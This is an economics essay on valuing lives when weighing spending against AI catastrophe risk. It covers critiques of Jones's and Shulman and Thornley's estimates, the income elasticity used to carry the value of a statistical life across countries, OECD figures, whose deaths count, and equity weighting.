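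The problem seems to be a mismatch of units. One period in the model lasts ten years, and the effectiveness term accounts for this, so ten years of spending buy ten years' worth of safety. But the cost side compares a value of life measured in years of consumption with a payment measured in ten-year periods, so the person gets the benefit of ten years of payments and is charged for only one. The mismatch is in the March 2025 draft, and Jones repeats the same calibration and simulation results in slides from August 2025.

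If the cost is charged for all ten years, the best spending is zero in the baseline and at both $5 million and $15 million per life, and it would be zero in most of the simulated runs. For a ten-year programme, the rough estimate falls from 1.8 per cent of GDP to 0.18 per cent, or about $56 billion a year.

This still leaves a case for spending, but that case depends far more on the assumed risk. The table shows the best share of GDP to spend each year for ten years, counting the full cost and keeping everything else as in Jones's baseline.

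| Risk if nobody spends anything | VSL $5 million | VSL $10 million | VSL $14.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 per cent | 0.6 | 8.3 | 12.1 |
| 10 per cent | 8.3 | 15.8 | 19.6 |

Using the median risks of 5 and 10 per cent from the survey of AI researchers mostly restores Jones's large spending figures, and 15.8 per cent of GDP is the right share for a risk of 10 per cent. The VSL still matters a good deal near the point where spending becomes worthwhile. At a risk of 5 per cent, doubling it from $5 million to $10 million raises the best share from almost nothing to a twelfth of GDP.

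The survey medians can't go straight into the model, however, because the researchers were estimating the chance of human extinction or "permanent and severe disempowerment", and people could presumably survive disempowerment. The VSL doesn't cover what people would pay to avoid losing control of the future. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) similarly objects that work like Jones's assumes a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human ones) will harm people, without analyzing what incentives it would have to harm or help them. An analyst who starts with the probability of losing control also needs the probability that people would then die, before multiplying by any VSL.

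### How much safety a dollar buys

The cost of preventing one expected death gives a way to compare the two calculations without choosing a VSL. Shulman and Thornley's measures cost $400 billion and prevent 181,500 expected American deaths, or $2.2 million per expected death. With their discounting, the figure is $4.3 million, the break-even VSL given earlier. In Jones's baseline, even the first dollars spent, which are the most productive, prevent an expected death for about $25 million.

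Every American agency's VSL, including the low and high ends of its range, lies between $4.3 million and $25 million. Whichever of these figures they use, people who accept Shulman and Thornley's view of what money can achieve should fund the measures, and people who accept Jones's baseline should spend nothing. The long argument over whether the right VSL is $8 million or $14 million therefore doesn't change either conclusion.

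The gap comes mostly from different assumptions about how much the spending lowers the risk. In Jones's baseline, spending $400 billion, about 1.3 per cent of a year's GDP, lowers the risk by 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction at least 22 times as large for the same amount. Their reduction covers three kinds of catastrophe and Jones's covers one, but that can't account for a difference this large.

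Neither Jones nor Shulman and Thornley offer much evidence for how much risk spending would remove. Jones's baseline value of one half for effectiveness is a round number in the middle of a range that runs from 0 to 0.99. His curve also makes it hard to represent a neglected field, where the first few billion dollars might achieve far more than the next few trillion. In his baseline, the first dollar removes only about 1.4 times as much risk as the average dollar would if the whole first year's GDP were spent. If AI safety has cheap, useful projects that nobody has funded, his model will understate what they could achieve. Shulman and Thornley's approach suits that situation better, but it requires a list of projects and an estimate of how much each would help, and they provide these only in outline for AI.

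Jones's smallest recommendation is probably the easiest to defend. In the August slides he calls it "straightforward" to justify spending a third of 1 per cent of GDP, or about $100 billion a year, on safety. In his model, with the full cost counted, this is worthwhile at a risk of 5 per cent and a VSL of $10 million, because the first dollars spent prevent expected deaths at about $5 million each. It would not be worthwhile at a risk of 1 per cent unless safety spending works considerably better than he assumes.

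### Older values and their later use

Economists and lawyers were valuing human extinction in this way before AI was a serious concern. The American judge Richard Posner did so in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), which covers asteroids, bioterrorism, climate change and a hypothetical particle accelerator accident. He considered superintelligent machines but set them aside because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. According to *The Big One* (2007), Parson's review of the book, Posner valued a life at $2 million for most risks but at $50,000 for risks of death below 1 in a million. He put the cost of extinction by an asteroid at $600 trillion by counting 6 billion deaths, doubling that to allow for future people who would never live, and multiplying by $50,000.

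Posner argued that people tend to ignore very small risks, that studies of risky choices don't cover them, and that willingness to pay may behave as strangely for tiny risks as it does for large ones. Parson finds none of this "remotely persuasive". People do sometimes ignore tiny risks, but they overestimate the ones they dread or cannot control, and extinction seems to be one of those. The value per unit of risk changes when risks are large, but in standard theory it approaches a constant as they become small.

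The two values also have the strange result that killing a quarter of humanity costs five times as much as killing everyone. Posner considered a smaller asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, with a probability of about 1 in 250,000 a year. Because that probability is above his cut-off, he valued each death at $2 million, for a total of $3 quadrillion. This inconsistency did little harm in his book, because he used the low value only to get a lower bound and concluded that more protection against asteroids was warranted anyway.

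Posner's VSL of $50,000 does more harm when others borrow it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) estimates the economic impact of a scenario in which an AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons. It uses Posner's method, with a VSL of $50,000, to get $600 trillion, then counts all the wealth in the world to get $487 trillion, and takes the midpoint of $543.5 trillion as its estimate. The agreement between the two methods offers little reassurance, because the world's wealth happens to be about $59,000 per person, close to a VSL that was already about a hundredth of the normal one. Posner would not have used $50,000 here, because a 1 per cent risk over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, far above his cut-off for using that figure. At his ordinary $2 million, the deaths of 8.3 billion people come to $16.6 quadrillion, even without the doubling for future people.

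Posner used a higher figure for Americans in a talk reported by Reason magazine. He valued a bioterrorist attack that killed 100 million of them at $1 quadrillion, based on $7 million per life plus $300 trillion for pain and suffering. Since he valued a life at $50,000, $2 million or $7 million depending on the disaster, anyone citing "Posner's value" in an AI estimate should specify which figure they mean.

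In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, Matheny (2007) argued that preventing extinction could have a high expected value because it preserves all future human lives, and he estimated the cost-effectiveness of preventing extinction-level asteroid impacts as an example. Most of the benefit in such a calculation comes from the number of future people, so the value placed on each one hardly matters. Shulman and Thornley warn advocates against counting benefits as longtermists do and then comparing the result with the cost-effectiveness thresholds of ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which officials set with living people in mind. They cite Matheny's paper as an example of this.

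### Work from 2026

The most detailed recent model of spending on AI safety, in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), does not use a VSL. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power among safety research, research that makes its models more capable, and paying customers. A regulator minimizes the probability of catastrophe while capping how much service customers can lose, so the model needs no value for a life. The risks are far higher than Jones's. In one scenario, the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent if the company proceeds at full speed, and shifting computing power from customers to safety research cuts it to 51 per cent. In the other, it falls from 25 to 14 per cent. Customers lose about two months' worth of service over the period. Gan describes these numbers as a conditional scenario built from risk judgements, not as estimates.

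With reductions this large, the choice of VSL would hardly matter. If everyone died in the catastrophe, cutting its probability by 11 points would prevent about 38 million expected American deaths. Preventing them would be worth more than $530 trillion at $14.2 million each, and more than $110 trillion, over three years of American GDP, at the British figure. Multiplying deaths by a VSL is doubtful for a risk reduction of this size, and the catastrophe in this model is a permanent loss of human control, which need not kill anyone. But if a modest loss of service really reduced the risk that much, it would be hard to find a VSL low enough to make the loss not worth accepting.

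In the January 2026 interview with Gilson, Jones put the right amount to spend at 1 per cent of GDP or more, over $310 billion a year. In May the economist and Australian minister Andrew Leigh used Jones's result in a lecture, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh gives Jones's baseline as "above 8 per cent" of GDP, but that is the average of the simulations, and the baseline was 15.8 per cent. Leigh also describes the calculation as combining the VSL with the world's population, but Jones used an American VSL and American consumption. His percentages hold for another country only if people there also value their lives at about 180 times their annual consumption.

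## How is a figure from a rich country carried over to other countries?

When economists need a VSL for a poorer country that nobody has studied well, they usually start from a rich country's figure and scale it by income:

VSL in the new country = base VSL × (income in the new country ÷ income in the base country)^ε

Here ε is the income elasticity. The Department of Transportation updates its figure with the same formula, comparing incomes in two years instead of two countries.

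If the American VSL is $14.2 million and another country's average income is a twentieth of the American average, an elasticity of 1 gives that country a VSL of $710,000, also a twentieth of the American figure. With an elasticity of 0.5, the multiplier is the square root of a twentieth, about 0.22, and the VSL is about $3.2 million. With an elasticity of 1.5, the multiplier is about one eighty-ninth and the VSL is about $160,000. The highest of these figures is twenty times the lowest, so the result still depends heavily on the elasticity after an analyst has chosen a base value.

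### Which elasticities are plausible

An elasticity of 1 means that people in both countries would give up the same share of their income for the same cut in risk. Below 1, poorer people would give up a larger share than richer people, and above 1 they would give up a smaller share.

Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, show why an elasticity below 1 is hard to believe for very poor countries. In 2007, income per head, adjusted for price differences, was about $46,000 in the United States and $1,900 in sub-Saharan Africa. With a VSL of $6.3 million, an American would pay $630, or 1.4 per cent of a year's income, to cut the risk of dying that year by 1 in 10,000. With an elasticity of 0.5, someone on the average sub-Saharan income would pay $130 for the same cut, or 7 per cent of their income. With an elasticity of zero, they would pay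 the full $630, a third of their income. People that poor need most of their money for food, shelter and basic health care, and many other purchases would do more for their survival per dollar. American agencies were then using elasticities of about 0.4 to 0.55, which came mostly from studies of rich countries. Those values may be fine for adjusting an American VSL for a decade of income growth, but not for carrying it over to a country as poor as Uganda.

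An elasticity above 1 avoids this problem but can run into another. At 1.5, the same person would pay $5.29, or 0.3 per cent of income, which is believable for someone with more urgent needs. But a person's VSL should not be lower than the income they can still expect to earn, because surviving brings that income and everything else that makes life worth living. In the simplest model, a person gets utility u(c) from surviving to consume an amount c, and nothing from dying. Then

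VSL = u(c) ÷ u′(c)

where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before, so the last dollar is worth less than the average dollar, and the VSL must be greater than c.

Hammitt and Robinson tested the transfer formula on a dozen countries by checking whether each country's VSL was at least as high as a typical resident's discounted future income. With an income elasticity of 1, it was in every country. With 1.5, Uganda's VSL was $17,900, while a typical Ugandan's future income, discounted at 3 per cent a year, was about $20,500. With 2, Liberia's VSL was $300, roughly one year's income. They concluded that analysts should try several elasticities and use future income or consumption as a lower bound.

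Countries differ in more than income. Hammitt (2017), in *Extrapolating the value per statistical life between populations*, examines the other differences with a model in which people also care about what they leave to their heirs. A higher background risk of death raises the VSL, because people mind spending money less if they may not live to use it, but if 99 per cent of people survive the year instead of 99.9 per cent, the VSL rises by less than 1 per cent. Longer life expectancy could raise or lower the VSL. A person with more years ahead has more to lose by dying, but someone living on fixed savings also has to make the money last longer, and so is less willing to spend it on safety. Better health could also raise or lower the VSL. Family support, religion and medical care may matter a good deal, but the size and direction of their effects are unknown.

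In the same model, the elasticity must exceed the person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Estimates of relative risk aversion run from about 0.5 to 2.5, and the financial literature typically puts it at 2 or more. The model therefore points to a high elasticity, though this lower limit is only as reliable as the model. Surveys in rich countries have often found elasticities of 0.1 to 0.4, which are difficult to reconcile with it.

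Analysts also have to choose a measure of income. In Hammitt's comparison, Americans are about 20 times richer than Vietnamese people by gross domestic product per head and about 30 times richer by household consumption. The choice of exchange rate can matter more. In 2015, according to Robinson and colleagues, India's income per head was $1,600 at market exchange rates and $6,060 in international dollars. Using the second figure makes India's VSL 3.8 times as high if the income elasticity is 1, and more than 7 times as high if it is 1.5. International dollars are better for judging what people can afford, but a total in international dollars is not directly comparable with the cost of a safety programme paid for in American dollars.

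### What the studies found

Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, collected 953 VSL estimates from 68 wage-risk studies. Forty-three of the studies were American, and the rest came from 13 other countries, including Chile, India, Japan and Poland. Viscusi and Masterman estimated the income elasticity by regressing the logarithm of the VSL on the logarithm of income. Within the United States it was 0.5 to 0.7, depending on whether they corrected for publication bias (the tendency of researchers and journals to leave out results that look wrong). In the other countries it was about 1.1, which was statistically indistinguishable from 1, so they used 1.

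"Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life" (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) derives values for 189 countries from an American VSL of $9.6 million in 2015. The average was $107,000 in low-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income countries and $6.4 million in high-income countries. With the paper's American income elasticity of 0.52, the low-income average would have been $931,000, and with an elasticity of 2 it would have been $1,000. The derived values are often well above those that governments use. Australia's was $10.3 million, while its official value was $2.7 million.

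The elasticity of 1.1 is weaker evidence about differences between countries than it looks. Viscusi and Masterman's regression gives each article its own baseline, so the elasticity comes from comparing estimates within the same article, and a wage-risk study usually covers a single country. It therefore mostly measures how the VSL varies with income among workers within a country such as Australia or Taiwan, and bears only indirectly on the difference in VSL between Switzerland and India.

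Masterman and Viscusi (2018), in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, repeated the exercise with stated-preference studies, which cover more poor countries. They began with 937 estimates from 23 countries and added 208 from nine studies of low- and middle-income countries. The overall elasticity was a little above 1, but between about 0.7 and 0.8 once they allowed for respondents' age and for the type and size of the risk. When they estimated it separately at different levels of VSL, it was about 1 where the VSL was below $2 million and between 0.55 and 0.85 above that. Surveys and wage studies have different weaknesses, so it is somewhat reassuring that both give an elasticity of about 1 for poorer countries and a lower one for richer countries.

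Robinson and colleagues prefer an elasticity of 1.5 for low- and middle-income countries. They found 27 VSL estimates from such countries and dropped 12 because the VSL was an implausible multiple of income. They then calculated the elasticity that would turn the American VSL into each remaining estimate. These elasticities ranged from 1.1 to 2.6, with a mean of 1.5. In choosing which estimates to drop, they thought it very unlikely that people in a poorer country would have a higher ratio of VSL to income than Americans, whose ratio is about 160. Their view is reasonable, but any ratio below the American one implies an elasticity above 1 by arithmetic. Their data therefore can't show that the elasticity is above 1, only suggest how far above 1 it might be if it is.

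Their default has a floor of 20 times annual income, for the reason Hammitt and Robinson gave. At an elasticity of 1.5, the floor takes effect when a country's income falls below one sixty-fourth of the American level. They also tell analysts to try 160 times income and 100 times income, the American and older OECD ratios. For a country with an income of $5,000 per person, the default gives $240,000, the American ratio $800,000 and the older OECD ratio $500,000. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* tests elasticities of 1.5 for low-income countries, 1.2 for middle-income countries and 1 for high-income countries.

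### The OECD's 2025 figures

The largest body of evidence is a 2025 OECD meta-analysis of more than 4,000 estimates from 277 wage, survey and consumer studies in 49 countries. According to the OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, most regressions on the full set of estimates gave an elasticity of 1.0 to 1.1. Separate regressions gave 1.2 to 2.1 for low- and middle-income countries and −0.6 to 1.5 for high-income countries, where most results were statistically insignificant. The same chapter cites Robinson and colleagues as recommending 1.0 to 1.2 for poorer countries, but that is their summary of other reviews.

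The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* uses an income elasticity of 1, and tests 0.5 for rich countries and 1.5 for the rest. Its base values, in 2022 dollars, are $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union, $7.1 million for the OECD's members and $2.7 million for the world. The American figure is about a third below the $12.5 million that the Department of Transportation used for the same year. The European figure is surprisingly close to the OECD's American one, given that Americans are considerably richer. The OECD acknowledges this and suggests that something other than income must explain it.

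These base values come from 156 of the 277 studies, those published since 2009. The raw average of the newer estimates is $5.5 million, but most of them are for rich countries. The OECD therefore multiplied the average by the ratio of the world's income per head to that of the countries studied, weighting each country by its population. Applying the same ratio to the statistical margin of error gives a range of about $1.8 million to $3.5 million around the global figure.

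For a single country, the OECD starts from the average VSL of the smallest group the country belongs to. The elasticity then matters less, because the incomes are closer together. Tanzania's VSL is about $240,000 with an elasticity of 1 and $127,000 with 1.5, a factor of 1.9. In the example of a country with a twentieth of American income, the same change in elasticity cuts the VSL by a factor of 4.5. Among rich countries, Luxembourg's VSL is $19.2 million with an elasticity of 1 and $12.1 million with 0.5. The drawback is that the VSL jumps at the boundary between groups. A country with an income of $13,485 per head would have a VSL of $1.7 million if it counted as high-income and $1.1 million if it did not. The OECD suggests averaging the two in such cases.

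### Publication bias and missing studies

All of this rests on published estimates, and there is good reason to think they are too high on average. Economists test for publication bias by comparing imprecise estimates with precise ones. If researchers published everything, the imprecise estimates would scatter evenly above and below the precise ones. When most of them are higher, some low estimates were probably not published, perhaps because a result implying that workers accept danger for no extra pay looks like a mistake. The OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates* cites corrections that cut the average VSL by 70 to 80 per cent in wage studies and by 90 per cent in surveys.

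The OECD did not correct for publication bias. It argues that the test for it has limits, partly because surveys often rule out a negative willingness to pay by design, and that no official guidance recommends adjusting for the bias. It did search for working papers and theses as well as journal articles, and it kept negative estimates. Its decision not to correct is defensible, but a 70 per cent correction would cut the American figure from $8.5 million to about $2.6 million.

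Publication bias can also distort estimates of the VSL's income elasticity. Viscusi and Masterman think that researchers outside the United States tend to judge their results against American estimates. In their data, the average VSL was $15.6 million outside the United States and $13.0 million within it, although incomes in the foreign samples were about 30 per cent lower. If researchers in poorer countries mostly publish figures close to American ones, the estimated elasticity will be too low. Viscusi and Masterman avoid foreign studies when choosing a base value because of this bias, but they still need them to estimate the elasticity.

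Good data are scarcest for the poorest countries, where the formula adjusts the rich-country figure most. The 26 studies that Robinson and colleagues found came from 15 countries, none of which is low-income today. In Viscusi and Masterman's data, only India and Pakistan were below high-income level. Only ten of the 18 surveys in the Robinson studies checked whether people would pay more for a larger cut in risk, and in four of the ten they would not pay significantly more. The people studied also often had incomes far from the national average. Where researchers reported individual incomes, the sample's mean ranged from 29 per cent to 290 per cent of national income per head, yet analysts normally use the national figure in the formula. Some researchers have begun to ask people in poorer countries directly, as Redfern, Li and colleagues did in Ghana and Kenya for *Lessons from Applying Value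 of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods*.

*System-wide investments generate health and enhance HIV, TB and malaria control*, a study of health spending in Malawi, required a value for a year of life. Extrapolating from the United States gave $2,427 with an elasticity of 1 and $426 with 1.5. The Malawian government had previously used $834. Raising the value shifts the preference from cheap treatments, even ones that do little, to treatments that save more years of life at a higher cost.

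### From single countries to a world total

An AI catastrophe could kill people in every country, so the analyst needs a global total as well as national values. The elasticity affects the total much less than it affects the value for a poor country. In a simplified world where 1 billion people have American incomes and 7 billion have a twentieth as much, a measure that cuts everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000 would prevent 100,000 expected deaths in the rich countries and 700,000 in the poor ones.

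| Income elasticity | VSL in poor countries | Benefit to rich countries | Benefit to poor countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3.2 million | $1.42 trillion | $2.22 trillion | $3.64 trillion |
| 1 | $710,000 | $1.42 trillion | $0.50 trillion | $1.92 trillion |
| 1.5 | $160,000 | $1.42 trillion | $0.11 trillion | $1.53 trillion |

The VSL in the poor countries varies by a factor of 20, but the total varies by a factor of only 2.4, because the benefit to the rich countries stays the same. Between elasticities of 1 and 1.5, the range economists disagree about most, the total changes by only a fifth. The poor countries' share of the benefit changes much more, from 61 per cent in the first row to 7 per cent in the last, although they have seven-eighths of the people in every row. Whether this way of counting is acceptable is an ethical question that no estimate of the elasticity can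 settle.

Applying the formula once, to the world's average income, gives the correct average VSL only if the elasticity is 1. In the simplified world, with an elasticity of 1.5, this method gives about $980,000, while the true average across the 8 billion people is $1.9 million. Anyone who wants to test the OECD's global value with a different elasticity therefore has to recalculate it country by country.

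At the OECD's VSL of $2.7 million, a 1-in-10,000 cut in the probability of extinction is worth about $2.2 trillion worldwide, in 2022 dollars. That is about a fifth of the earlier $11.8 trillion, which gave everyone the American VSL. Part of the difference is due to the OECD's lower starting point. Comparing results with and without the income adjustment shows the effect of income alone. *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card* put the cost of pandemic deaths from 2020 to 2022 at $29.4 trillion with an elasticity of 1, and at $75.8 trillion with an elasticity of zero, which gives everyone the American value.

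### Carrying the VSL forward to richer times

The OECD recommends raising a VSL for a later year in line with real income per head, then discounting the benefit back to the present. If incomes grow by 2 per cent a year, so does the VSL. Over ordinary horizons the changes are modest. For example, the global average VSL for the World Health Organization's member states should grow by about 1.3 per cent a year, to 9.77 million international dollars by 2100.

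The table starts from an American VSL of $14.2 million and extends the earlier example, in which incomes double before a catastrophe, to a tenfold rise in income.

| Change in real income | Elasticity 0.4 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | $18.7 million | $28.4 million | $40.2 million |
| Rises tenfold | $35.7 million | $142 million | $449 million |

The first two elasticities are the EPA's middle value and the Department of Transportation's. The 1.5 is close to what Costa and Kahn found for American workers between 1940 and 1980, according to Hammitt and Robinson. Studies that follow one population over time have tended to give high figures like this. In Taiwan, income per head grew 2.5-fold between 1982 and 1997, and the VSL grew much faster, which implied an elasticity of 2 to 3. In China, researchers ran the same kind of survey in 2005 and 2016 and found that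 the VSL had risen 25-fold, which implied an elasticity of about 3.

High estimates of income elasticity probably overstate the effect of income. A later analysis of Taiwan by Hammitt and others first gave elasticities of 2 to 5, but these fell to between 0.65 and 0.91 once the researchers allowed for workers choosing their wage and job risk together. A pair of Czech surveys five years apart gave 0.77. When the OECD used only changes within countries over time, its estimate was 1.6, with a margin of error from −1.5 to 4.8, which includes both no effect and a very strong one.

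Very fast growth would take the formula well beyond this evidence. The fastest growth in these studies roughly tripled incomes in eleven years, from a low starting point, and nobody has observed an already rich country growing tenfold in a decade. Comparisons between people at one time suggest that the elasticity falls as incomes rise, which would make the right-hand column of the table too high. The long-run studies suggest the opposite, but workplaces became safer over the periods they cover and attitudes to danger may have changed, and these effects are hard to separate from that of income. The OECD also warns that changes in industries and in the make-up of the population may alter how people trade money against risk. If AI replaces much of today's work, wages in dangerous jobs may be a poor guide to what people would pay for safety.

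Who gets the extra income also matters. The OECD points out that income per head can grow without individual incomes changing in the same way, as happens when inequality rises. Suppose AI doubled American output, but most of the gain went to the owners of data centres and median earnings did not change. The OECD's method would double the VSL, while the Department of Transportation's would leave it unchanged because it uses median earnings. The Department's figure seems closer to what a typical person would be willing to pay, although the average across the population would have risen.

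The discount rate has to change along with the VSL. If incomes rose tenfold in ten years and the VSL rose in proportion, to $142 million, discounting at 3 per cent would make it worth about $106 million today. But people who expect to be ten times richer have little reason to save, so interest rates would be far above 3 per cent. In the standard model of saving, if the value of an extra dollar falls in proportion as income rises, a dollar in ten years is worth a tenth of a dollar now. The two effects then cancel, leaving the future VSL worth $14.2 million in today's money, before any allowance for impatience. Hammitt's lower limit on the elasticity implies that the VSL should rise somewhat faster than the dollar loses value, so the effects should not cancel completely. Even so, an analyst who raises the VSL for explosive growth but keeps an ordinary discount rate could overstate the benefit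 several times over. It is safer to give the result at today's incomes first, then show the effect of growth separately with a matching discount rate.

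## Should the figure differ between countries, and whose lives count?

The estimated benefit of preventing a global AI catastrophe depends on two separate choices: whose gains and losses the analysis counts, known as standing, and whether the value of each counted life varies with national income or is uniform. At the OECD's American VSL of $8.5 million, lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 10,000 is worth about $289 billion if only people in the United States count, about $2.2 trillion if everyone counts and values follow income, and about $7.1 trillion if everyone counts at the American value.

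Valuing lives differently by country attracts far more anger than counting only domestic lives. That is odd, because an analysis that leaves foreigners out gives their deaths a value of zero.

### Whose deaths go into the total

In the 2003 version of Circular A-4, which American agencies follow, OMB tells them to focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents and to report any effects abroad separately (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). For the extinction measure, the main estimate would cover the 34,000 expected deaths prevented in the United States, and a supplementary table could cover the 796,000 prevented abroad.

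In April 2023 OMB proposed revising Circular A-4 to reflect what Hay and Xie (*Circular A-4*, 2023) describe as new developments in economic and scientific understanding. Under the draft, agencies would count effects on noncitizens abroad in certain cases. Chachko's *Internationalizing Regulatory Review* lists several, including rules that affect American interests such as foreign policy and national security, and rules on cross-border harms where counting everyone would support international cooperation. The final version kept this approach, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). Agencies that made a global estimate still had to add one for Americans alone, unless they could not reasonably separate the two.

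In practice, the difference is therefore mostly in which total comes first. Before the return to the 2003 text, there would have been a good case for giving a rule on AI safety the global treatment, since an AI catastrophe would cross every border and the United States would want other countries to restrain their own developers. That treatment is no longer an option.

Cordes suggests a middle course that fits either version. Cost-benefit analysis rests on what Americans will pay, and they will pay something to protect people in other countries, though research suggests they value a dollar of benefit abroad less than a dollar of benefit at home. An agency could therefore treat the full foreign benefit as an upper bound and discount it. If, for illustration, Americans valued foreign benefits at 10 cents on the dollar, the extinction measure's foreign benefit of about $1.95 trillion would add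 $195 billion to the domestic $289 billion, an increase of two-thirds. Estimating the true discount would require separate surveys.

A standard objection to counting altruism in this way is that people who care about what others gain also care about what others pay, so an analysis that includes only the gains will recommend too much spending. Shulman and Thornley accept this point but note that it doesn't apply to future generations, who will not pay for what present people fund. It also doesn't apply to foreigners, as long as Americans pay for the whole programme.

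### The social cost of carbon as a precedent

The United States has already counted foreign deaths in its estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the dollar value of the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. A ton emitted in Ohio warms the whole planet, so most of the damage happens abroad.

The Obama administration put the social cost of carbon at $43 a ton, according to Policy Interns' *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2025). The first Trump administration counted only damage within the United States, raised the discount rate, and arrived at $3 to $5. The Biden administration returned to counting global damage, with a figure of $51, and the EPA later proposed $190. Because the discount rate also changed, these numbers don't isolate the effect of counting only domestic damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* traces the domestic approach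 to the 2003 circular, which also set the default discount rates of 3 and 7 per cent.

The EPA's draft, which produced the $190 figure, valued each death in proportion to income per head in the country where it occurred. A Canadian life was therefore worth over 16 times as much as a Haitian one, as Heins reports in *The tricky business of putting a dollar value on a human life*. The same method made a Qatari life worth almost twice an American one, which Common Dreams' *Is the Life of a Poor Person Worth Less* cites in an angry attack on the whole approach. Shimberg (2023) writes in a Yale thesis on the change that it departed from the EPA's past practice. The agency published the final version, *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), alongside its rule on oil and gas emissions.

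Within the United States the EPA does the opposite. Its policy, which Farrow quotes in *When All Lives Matter Equally*, is to apply a single VSL to everyone its programmes affect. A death in Mississippi counts the same as a death in Massachusetts, despite the large difference in income. It is hard to find a principle that justifies adjusting for income between countries but not between states. The reason is more likely political, since no American official could defend a lower figure for Mississippi.

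The precedent is no longer in force. A memorandum from OMB's regulatory office, Clark's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"* (2025), confirms that the government no longer maintains a uniform social cost of carbon. Agencies are to consider only domestic effects unless the law requires more. Even where a court requires them to estimate emissions in tons, they should not convert the tons into dollars, because in OMB's view the uncertainties are too great. These include future economic growth, future population and the right discount rate, which would also be uncertain in an estimate for AI.

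### Why Shulman and Thornley count only Americans

Shulman and Thornley's $646 billion covers American deaths alone. In a note, they call saving foreign lives morally important and cite the Biden administration's social cost of carbon as a reason to count them. But they aim to show that the American government should spend more even if it cares only about Americans. They also calculate a figure that counts only Americans already alive in 2025, who would receive about 80 per cent of the American life-years saved. This reduces the total to $517 billion, still more than the $400 billion cost.

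That caution has aged well. The carbon precedent has gone, and the main calculation never needed it.

Counting deaths worldwide greatly lowers the break-even VSL. A fall of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of an event that kills 5 billion people prevents 5 million expected deaths worldwide, against 181,500 in the United States. The same $400 billion then comes to $80,000 per expected death prevented, or about $157,000 with their discounting, compared with $4.3 million when only Americans are counted. The measures would therefore pass at almost any VSL proposed for the world as a whole.

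### The case for country-specific values

Suppose a safety measure costs $50 a person and cuts each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. At a VSL of $14.2 million, an American would pay up to $142 for it. Someone in a country with a twentieth of American income, and a VSL of $710,000, would pay up to $7.10. If that country's government used the American VSL, the measure would easily pass a cost-benefit test, and each citizen would give up $50 they would rather have spent on food or medicine for something worth $7.10 to them.

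Cass Sunstein, the law professor who co-wrote Homeland Security's memorandum on the VSL, has long defended country-specific values, arguing that forcing poor people to buy more safety than they want does not help them. He limits the argument to cases where the people protected also bear the cost, and does not think it implies that a rich donor should care less about deaths in poor countries.

For climate policy, Krutilla, Viscusi and colleagues also recommend country-specific values, and they want analysts to publish national totals as well as a global one. OHE's *What is a life worth in climate policy?* summarizes a review of 121 studies in which VSLs ranged from about $0.6 million to more than $13 million. The lowest were in poorer countries, and there was hardly any work on Africa.

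### The case for a uniform value

The philosopher John Broome draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In *How to value a person's life*, Broome (2022) argues that people in poor countries will pay less for safety because money is worth more to them, not because their lives are worth less. Willingness to pay therefore measures the value of life in a unit that varies with income, and adding up the results across countries gives priority to saving the rich.

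Broome's remedy is to change the exchange rate used to compare countries. His method starts with what people in each country would pay for a little more life of a particular kind, with given health, comforts and so on. It assumes that such a life is equally good for whoever leads it, and sets the exchange rate so that the two amounts are equal. If an Indian would pay 400,000 rupees for a year of life for which an American would pay $100,000, then 4 rupees count for as much as a dollar, though they buy far less. Broome calls this the "value parity" rate. The crudest version gives the same value to a quality-adjusted life-year (QALY, one year of life in full health) everywhere. He admits that this version is very rough, but thinks it closer to the truth than treating all dollars as equal.

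Broome would go further and abolish traditional cost-benefit analysis. One of its faults, shown by the economist Tibor Scitovsky in 1941, is that it can approve a change and then approve reversing it. This fault matters less for AI spending than Broome's point about money, because it arises mainly when a policy is large enough to alter people's incomes or the prices they face. A safety programme costing a fraction of 1 per cent of national income is too small to do that.

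### Equity weighting

Equity weighting starts with what people would pay, then weights each dollar by how much it matters to them. In the simplest version, the weight is inversely proportional to income, so a dollar to someone with $4,000 a year counts 20 times as much as a dollar to someone with $80,000.

Both face a 1-in-10,000 risk of death that a measure would remove. At a VSL of $14.2 million, the richer person would pay $1,420. The table shows what the poorer person would pay at different income elasticities, and the value of that payment after weighting.

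| Income elasticity | Poorer person would pay | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $318 | $6,350 |
| 1 | $71 | $1,420 |
| 1.5 | $16 | $318 |

The two lives count equally only if the VSL rises with income exactly as fast as the value of an extra dollar falls. With these weights, that requires a VSL income elasticity of 1. At 0.5, the poorer person's life counts more than four times as much as the richer one's. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the 2023 circular suggested an elasticity of 1.4 for how fast an extra dollar loses value as income rises. That would make a dollar to the poorer person count about 66 times as much as a dollar to the richer one, so the poorer person's $71 would become about $4,700.

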